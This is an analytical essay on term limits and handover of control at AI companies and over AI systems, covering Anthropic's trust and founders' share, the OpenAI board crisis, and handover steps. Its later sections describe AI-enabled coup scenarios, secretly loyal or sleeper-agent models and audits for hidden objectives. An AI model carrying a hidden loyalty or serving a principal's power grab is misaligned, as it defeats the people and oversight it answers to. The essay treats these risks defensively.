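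Jerome Powell's decision to stay on the Federal Reserve board matters more. Chairmen usually leave the board when their time as chairman ends, but Powell remains an ordinary governor, and his term lasts until January 2028. Irwin (2026), in *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now*, counts him among four governors left over from Joe Biden's presidency, along with Cook, Michael Barr and Philip Jefferson. Trump appointed the other three, so if one of the four left and the Senate confirmed a replacement, Trump's appointees would have a majority.

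Appointees may not do what the president wants. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates under Warsh, although Trump had been pressing for lower ones. One analyst wrote that Trump seemed to believe the rest of the board had constrained Warsh. The rate decision is only partial evidence of what staggered terms can do, because representatives of the regional reserve banks also vote on rates.

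Irwin expects the Senate, which the Democrats won in November 2026, to become the main obstacle because it is likely to reject nominees it thinks are too close to the president. If Cook or one of the others left and nobody replaced them, the board would have three Trump appointees and three Biden appointees. Irwin adds that Powell, Barr and Jefferson may now feel freer to leave early, since they could trust the Senate to turn down a successor who would not protect the bank's independence.

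Members who can time their departure in this way have some influence over who replaces them. A governor who shares the president's views can leave while that president is in office, and one who doesn't can wait for the next president. The timing of vacancies then depends less on the staggered schedule and more on how long loyal members on both sides will wait for a friendly appointer. An institution could reduce this influence by having someone other than the current leader choose who serves out an unfinished term, or by drawing the replacement by lot from a list made before the vacancy arose.

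## Terms and turnover in the bodies that govern AI companies

A company's board can usually dismiss its chief executive. In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive, but he was back within a week.

Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts how OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had lost their confidence. The directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, an arrangement Altman had helped design so that the company could develop powerful AI without the usual market pressures. Microsoft, the main investor, then pressed for his return, as did venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable stakes in the company. Altman was chief executive again five days after his dismissal, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned.

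Outsiders can't easily judge whether the directors were right about Altman. They had the legal power to remove him but lost because the company needed the people who took his side. Presidents have kept to term limits when colleagues, judges or soldiers refused to help them stay. At OpenAI, investors and staff instead pressed the board to bring back the man it had removed. If AI systems did most of the employees' work, as Hadshar forecasts, a future board might have less to fear from a staff revolt and more to fear from a dismissed chief executive who could still give the systems orders.

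OpenAI has since restructured. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman selected the current board, and that nearly every director of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, also sits on the company's board. Foundation directors who objected to the board's decisions would therefore mostly be objecting to their own. Fried, a critic whom Fortune interviewed, thinks the directors are no more constrained than they were in 2023. He doesn't expect them to do anything crazy soon, but he worries that less congenial directors could succeed them, as he says happened at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

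In June 2026 OpenAI confidentially sent regulators a draft prospectus for selling shares to the public, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. OpenAI said then that it had not decided when to list.

### Why Anthropic created a trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and its filings describe some unusual rules about who can replace whom. Its seven founders had all worked at OpenAI. After OpenAI dismissed Altman, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at his company.

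As Anthropic explained in 2023, normally only stockholders can elect, remove and sue a company's directors. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company for their own interests, but the general public can't, even though it might suffer most if powerful AI went wrong. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may legally weigh the public interest against profit, but the public has no way to make them do so.

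The company therefore set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five people with no financial stake in Anthropic. It gave the Trust the power to elect and remove some of the directors, rising to a majority within four years. Anthropic expected the trustees to intervene in extreme cases rather than in everyday business, for example to make sure that leaders check a new model for catastrophic risks instead of prioritizing the race to market.

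The design mainly protects the company from its investors. The Trust could help against a leader who misused his position only if the trustees were independent of him and had enough votes on the board.

### One-year terms without a limit

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust after a year of searches and interviews, looking for thoughtfulness, strong character and an understanding of AI's risks. Since then the sitting trustees have elected new ones. All trustees serve one-year terms. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers who helped design the Trust, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the terms are meant to have trustees re-evaluated often by their peers. Neither the company's announcement nor the lawyers' account mentions a limit on reappointment.

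The one-year term therefore serves as yearly vetting, which helps only if it catches corrupt people often enough. Trustees who work together may detect more than a polygraph would, but they may be reluctant to vote out a colleague, just as Brutus expected people to be reluctant to remove senators.

Most of the trustees have changed anyway. When Anthropic announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, was joining, it said that two founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, had finished their terms. By October 2026 Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was the only one of the original five left. He was serving with Richard Fontaine, who heads a think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard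 astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. At least nine people have held the five seats in about three years. But Shah has been the chair throughout, and a term limit would probably matter most for that post.

Kahn reports that Cuéllar left his position as a trustee in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. The move may not have affected anything he did as a trustee, but even a trustee who owns no shares can hope for a job at the company, which is one of the kinds of influence that worried Bagg. Barring trustees from working for the company for some years after they leave would remove that hope, though it might put off some good candidates.

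Trustees who choose their own successors could also entrench a faction. If they decide by simple majority, which may not be the rule, three allies among the five could decline to reappoint the other two, replace them with allies, and hold every seat within a year. Long, staggered terms would slow this down. Before Stubbs joined, two seats were empty, so two allies would have been a majority.

The trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive when choosing new trustees, and consider their views. Morley and colleagues present this requirement as a way to balance independence with accountability. Trustees who answered to nobody would also be a risk. But the requirement gives the chief executive a say in choosing people who may later have to consider whether he should keep his job.

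The trustees also depend on the company for information. They can ask for whatever is reasonably appropriate to their purpose, but Anthropic may refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense.

### How many directors the Trust controls

The Trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It can only elect and remove directors, who can dismiss him. The board has seven seats, so dismissing him would take four votes.

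In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) worked out who held the board seats in early October, before the listing. Common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. Investors had elected one director and the Trust three. The Trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three Trust directors and three others, and the chief executive could break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. For about five months, the Trust had the right to choose a majority of the board, but its directors could not win a contested vote without another director's support. If the trustees had agreed on a reserve list before Kreps left, they could have filled the seat at once.

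The rules for the listed company make one board seat harder for the Trust to control. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" a majority of the directors. But Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust elects only three of them directly. It nominates a seventh director, whom the board can't appoint or remove without the consent of its nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Nasdaq normally requires this committee to be independent but exempts companies in which one holder controls the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

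If the Trust's three directors voted to dismiss the chief executive and the seventh director sided with him, the vote would fail four to three. The Trust could not replace the seventh director without the committee's agreement. The founders could not put an ally in that seat on their own, because the Trust makes the nomination.

| Position at Anthropic | Who chooses | Length of service | Who can end it |
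|---|---|---|---|
| Five trustees | The sitting trustees, after consulting the directors and chief executive | One year, with no published limit on reappointment | Trustees can decline to reappoint; other rules unpublished as of early October 2026 |
| Three directors | The Trust | Three-year staggered terms once the founders' special share lapses | The Trust |
| Seventh director | The Trust, with the nominating committee's consent | The same | The Trust, with the committee's consent |
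| Three other directors | Stockholders, with the founders casting 50.1% of the votes | The same | Stockholders |
| Founders, as holders of the special share | Nobody; all seven founders hold it together | No fixed end | It lapses about 18 months after fewer than three founders remain |
| Chief executive | The board | No limit in the company's 2023 account or the lawyers' | The board |

Everyone in the table got the position by election, appointment or founding the company. None of the rules uses a draw.

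### The founders' share

Before the listing, Anthropic created one Class F share and gave it to a company that the seven founders own together. The share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. The founders' own stock comes to only about a tenth of the company, based on the holdings in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and the valuations in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

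In its filing, Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns investors that some decisions may conflict with their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Protecting leaders from stockholders can also let them ignore good advice. The Straits Times gives the example of Meta, which for years resisted shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue.

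Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use the share, so directing it takes four votes while all seven remain. The Straits Times contrasts this with SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic in AI and whose stock market listing concentrated power in Elon Musk.

Seven voters are safer than one, but the advantage shrinks if nobody leaves. With the illustrative inputs used earlier, a single controller has a 27 percent chance of being corrupt after ten years, while the chance that at least four of seven voters are corrupt is about 9.5 percent. After twenty years, the figures are 46 and 42 percent. This assumes that each founder changes independently, which is probably too optimistic for a group that includes a brother and sister and has worked together for years.

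No founder has a fixed term. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes the only rule that ends the founders' control. If fewer than three of the seven remain in the group for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the special share disappears. Until then, the share keeps its 50.1 percent, so each departure gives the remaining founders a larger say. With three founders left, any two could direct the share.

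After the share lapses, the board will divide into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms. KSL notes that most large American companies have moved the other way and now elect every director each year. Staggering would add little protection while the Trust could still elect and remove a majority of the board, because an outsider could win at most three seats. It would matter more if the Trust lost its power. The filing also requires directors to keep following the company's public benefit provisions even if someone else gets hold of the Trust's share.

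### Who can overrule the Trust

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the listing, argues that stockholders can apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust. It criticizes Anthropic for not publishing the details or showing that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

Anthropic had disclosed this power in 2023, explaining that it regarded the Trust as an experiment and thought people rarely get something like this right on the first try. It expected the trustees to agree to most changes, along with the board or the stockholders. But a large enough majority of stockholders could make changes without the trustees' consent, and the majority required would grow as the Trust became more powerful.

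Such a power would be useful if three allied trustees took over the Trust, because the public could not vote them out and the stockholders would be the main defence. But stockholders could also use it against honest trustees who had become inconvenient. The risk depends on how large the majority has to be and who holds the votes. Hundreds of investors with different interests would find it harder to combine against honest trustees than a few people who already work together.

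loops found no provision in the company's certificate of incorporation that let other stockholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's share into ordinary stock required the Trust's own consent. Any override must therefore be in the agreement that governs the Trust, which was not public in early October 2026. A second private agreement might even commit the Trust to choosing directors in certain ways. loops wanted the company to publish both and thought it might do so as part of the listing.

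Another blogger, thezvi, read the company's prospectus closely and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees join them. Employees vote on a few special matters through a separate class of shares, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Employees who saw an abuse could refuse to join the founders. But OpenAI's staff took the chief executive's side in 2023, and Anthropic's employees also own stock that might lose value in a public fight.

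thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like a good body for corporate governance and not one for AI safety. Head Topics quotes two academics with related doubts. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the Trust can hold the company to account on matters such as AI safety only up to a point. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when serving the public becomes costly.

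## Handing over control of an AI system when a term ends

A term limit can end a principal's appointment on a fixed date, but it doesn't revoke his access to the AI systems. If he can still give them orders, he keeps much of the power that should have passed to his successor.

### What can outlast the person

A principal can leave at least six things behind, or take them with him:

- **Credentials and keys.** He may still know a password, hold a security card or have an account that nobody closed.
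- **Copies of the model.** Anyone who has its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run it on other computers without the organisation's permission.
- **Standing instructions.** The system may still follow orders he gave months ago, such as a rule to send him certain reports.
- **Running agents.** AI systems that he set to work on long tasks may carry on after he leaves, with the access he gave them.
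- **Stored memory.** The notes that a system keeps between sessions may still describe him as the person in charge.
- **The model itself.** Someone may have trained it to favour him.

A diligent successor can find most of these and cancel them. Copies of the system are harder to deal with, because changing a password doesn't affect a copy that someone already has elsewhere. A model trained to favour someone is harder still, because it may behave normally until that person's interests are at stake.

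In the simple model of terms, a corrupt holder loses all influence when he leaves. Suppose instead that every holder who is corrupt when his term ends tries to keep control through the system, and that each handover has some chance of removing everything earlier holders left behind. With 4-year terms and the same illustrative inputs as before, about 13 percent of honestly vetted holders are corrupt when they leave. The table gives the chance that a former holder still has control when the fifth person takes over, after 16 years.

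| Chance that each handover removes former holders' control | Chance that one still has it after 16 years |
|---|---|
| 0% | 43% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 1.4% |

If one person had held the post for all 16 years, the chance that he was corrupt by then would be 39 percent. Short terms without a real handover are therefore slightly worse than one long term, because each newcomer adds a risk and former holders keep their influence.

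### Loyalty to a person or to an office

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, where Hadshar works, examines how a head of state, a military official or the leader of an AI company could use AI to seize power. It concerns systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, far beyond what AI could do when the study was published.

In one of its scenarios, about open loyalty, military officials buy robots to replace soldiers during a crisis, and the head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never specify which takes priority, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out his illegal orders.

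When a president's term ends, robots built to obey him pass to his successor if the developers told them to obey whoever holds the office, but remain his if they obey him by name. Loyalty to the office is clearly better, but it doesn't restrain the current president, and someone still has to tell the system who that is. A system built to obey El Salvador's lawful president would presumably have kept obeying Bukele after his new judges reinterpreted the constitution to let him run again.

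Forethought also considers secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve the law and the public while covertly advancing one person's interests. It thinks leaders inside AI projects pose the greatest risk, especially if they have already replaced their employees with AI systems loyal to them, because then no human colleague would have to know. AI systems may help build the next generation, so a secret loyalty could also pass from one model to its replacement, and a successor who switched to a newer model might not get rid of it.

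Forethought recommends several safeguards to developers:

- They should write rules that forbid AI systems to help with a coup. Systems that do AI research should also refuse to help anyone get round security or add a secret loyalty.
- Several independent groups should test whether the systems follow these rules.
- Auditors should look for secret loyalties in the models, the training data and the code used for training.
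- Security should be strong enough to stop even senior executives from obtaining a model without its safeguards.
- Developers should share information about their models, and access to the most capable ones, with several independent organisations.

It also recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that no single person directs enough military systems to stage a coup.

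Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on his way to power. But it argues that he could not remove some of them by himself, such as government oversight, and that leaders may consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity. Nobody has tested this. For a handover, the most useful safeguard is probably securing the model against executives, since an executive who never had an unguarded copy can't take one when they leave.

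### Nuclear authority at noon

The president of the United States can order the use of nuclear weapons, and this authority passes to the next president without the outgoing one having to do anything. The Twentieth Amendment ends the president's term at noon on 20 January. Much of the procedure is secret, but by public accounts the president carries a card with codes that prove his identity to the military, and the old card stops working when the new president's card starts. Donald Trump lost the authority at noon on 20 January 2021 even though he had skipped his successor's inauguration and was in Florida.

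This works because the codes only identify the president. Military officers have to carry out the order, and they rely on the Constitution, not the president, for the date his term ends. An AI system, or the staff who operate it, would likewise need to learn who holds the office from a source the current holder doesn't control.

### The internet's master key

The Domain Name System turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. A digital key signs the records in the root zone, the top of that system, so that computers can detect forgeries. IANA, the part of the non-profit ICANN that looks after the root zone, publishes detailed rules for guarding the key.

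Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), the root zone key stays inside tamper-resistant devices, and staff can activate a device only if three of seven volunteers insert their smartcards. The volunteers may not be affiliated with the organisations that run the root zone. The cards stay on site in safe deposit boxes, and each volunteer keeps a key to a box. All the cards have the same PIN, which IANA publishes in the policy, so volunteers who leave don't know any useful secret.

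Seven other volunteers each hold a share of a key that can unlock the backup, and any five of them can restore it. Once a year, each must prove that they still have their share. The shares work much like those in Shamir's scheme.

IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* combines vetting with a loose form of rotation. Volunteers must pass a background check. After five years, IANA can require those who attend the signing ceremonies to retire, but it retires at most one of them for long service at each regular ceremony, so that the others can teach the newcomer. A volunteer who wants to resign must stay on until IANA has inducted a replacement.

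In practice many stay much longer. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 volunteers who attend ceremonies, three of whom have served for more than five years. Another seven hold backup shares and have no term limit, and three of them have served since 2010. Those three would need only two more holders to restore the backup, though they would also need to get at the encrypted copy, which IANA keeps in its own secure sites.

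IANA also changes the key itself, which ICANN (2026) calls a standard security practice. The latest change took place on 11 October 2026. According to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, ICANN announced four days later that it had finished the change as planned and was assessing reports that some systems were affected.

The change takes more than two years, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*:

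| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2025 | IANA publishes the new key alongside the old one |
| 10 February 2025 | Computers that update automatically should start to trust the new key |
| 11 October 2026 | The new key starts signing and the old one stops |
| 11 January 2027 | IANA plans to revoke the old key |
| 22 March 2027 | IANA plans to remove the old key from the root zone |

Computers that update automatically accept the new key only after it has appeared for a while under the old key's signature. The wait gives the people in charge time to notice a key they didn't create. But until January 2027 most of these computers still trust the old key, so anyone who had copied it could use it to forge records. Because a credential can remain dangerous after its owner stops using it, IANA's policy also requires staff to destroy expired private keys at every site.

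IANA now aims to change the DNS root key about every three years, partly so that people and software stay used to changing it. The first two keys were each used for about eight years. If an organisation handed over control of an AI system only once a decade, probably nobody there would remember how to do it.

### An hour of forgotten access

In February 2025 a contractor that held data for US government agencies dismissed twin brothers, Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, on a video call. The company cut off Sohaib's access during the call but not Muneeb's. According to Information Age's *Double trouble*, Muneeb spent the next 56 minutes blocking changes to some databases, deleting others and destroying evidence. The brothers deleted around 96 databases.

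A grand jury indicted both men that November, according to HHS-OIG's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases* (2025). A jury later convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, trafficking in passwords and illegally possessing a firearm, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. Muneeb signed a plea deal and then tried to withdraw it.

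Vetting had also failed in this case. Both brothers had pleaded guilty to hacking offences in 2015, but Sims reports in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired* that the company's extensive background checks missed this. Sims writes that the brothers were fired because their convictions were discovered, while Information Age attributes the firing to their misuse of a password from a government database.

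The company revoked one Akhter's access but forgot the other's. Overlooking an AI agent that a departing principal had started, and that had its own credentials, could do as much damage. The Akhters were also ordinary employees dismissed with immediate effect, whereas a principal under a term limit knows his last day years ahead and can prepare.

### Can anyone find a hidden loyalty?

Forethought's 2025 study cited demonstrations of "sleeper agents", models that conceal their true goals until they can act on them, as evidence that secret loyalties are feasible. Forethought expected these loyalties to be very hard to detect, particularly if the developer's technology was well ahead of the auditors'.

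A test that Anthropic published in March 2025, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, was more encouraging. Researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams, who didn't know what it was, to investigate. Three teams found it. The fourth team, which failed, could only use the model as a customer would, without access to its inner workings or training data.

The test suggests that a successor's auditors need full access to the model and to the record of how developers trained it. It is much weaker evidence of how often an audit would succeed against a real principal, because it used only one model, the teams knew it was an exercise, and nobody tried to keep the training records from them.

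Even a fairly good audit would leave some doubt. Suppose there is a 13 percent chance that the departing principal has left a hidden loyalty in the model, and that an audit would find it three times in four. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to about 3.6 percent. For a system that controls something very dangerous, that may still be too high. A second audit would help less if both teams used the same methods, since they would tend to miss the same things.

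### The handover, step by step

A handover for an AI principal could combine what computer security already does with several steps that are only proposals.

1. **Inventory.** Before the last day, people who don't work for the principal list every account, key, copy of the model, standing instruction, running agent and memory store connected with him. Inventories of keys are established practice, as at IANA. Including instructions, agents and memories is a proposal.
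2. **Revocation.** When the term ends, operators close all his accounts at once, along with those of aides who might act for him. This is established practice, though the Akhters' employer got it wrong. Stopping his agents and suspending his standing instructions until the successor approves them is a proposal.
3. **New keys.** Staff replace every key he could have seen, and revoke and destroy the old ones. This is established practice.
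4. **Return to a checked model.** The organisation goes back to a version of the model that outside experts have examined, and clears any memory added since. This is a proposal.
5. **Independent review.** Auditors examine every change to the model, its training data and its instructions during the term, and who approved each one. Auditing accounts when someone leaves office is at least as old as Athens, but auditing an AI model in this way is a proposal.
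6. **Waiting period.** Until the review is over, and for some time afterwards, the former principal may not direct, advise or work for anyone who runs the system. Similar breaks are established for company auditors, but this use is a proposal.

Step four probably requires the biggest sacrifice. If the organisation restores the version in use before the term began, it removes everything the principal could have changed, but loses up to four years of progress. Few organisations would accept that while AI is improving so quickly. If outsiders checked a version every six months, the organisation could restore the last one checked and lose at most six months, but that version would still contain any hidden loyalty the checks had missed. A compromise would be to run the older version only for the most dangerous tasks, such as changing security settings or training the next model.

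The organisation must also be able to prove that it has restored the right version. When outside experts approve a model, they can compute a short digital fingerprint of the file and give copies to several bodies. If anyone alters the file afterwards, its fingerprint will no longer match those copies. But the fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty the model already had when the experts approved it.

The review needs records that the principal could not edit, and reviewers whom neither he nor his successor chose.

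The waiting period gives the reviewers time to work while the principal still has something to lose. The organisation could go on paying him but withhold part of the money until the review ends, much like the pension that Barro suggested for officials in their last term. He would have to answer the successor's questions, preferably through someone who keeps a record, so that his advice doesn't turn into instructions. These measures would not deter someone who already had a working copy of the model and didn't need the money.

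The incoming principal could also abuse a handover. A corrupt successor who received all the new keys and chose which version of the system to restore could take complete control in one day, while everyone was expecting changes. The people who carry out the handover should therefore answer to a body that neither the outgoing nor the incoming principal can dismiss. They could divide the new keys among several holders, as IANA does, so that the successor never has sole control.
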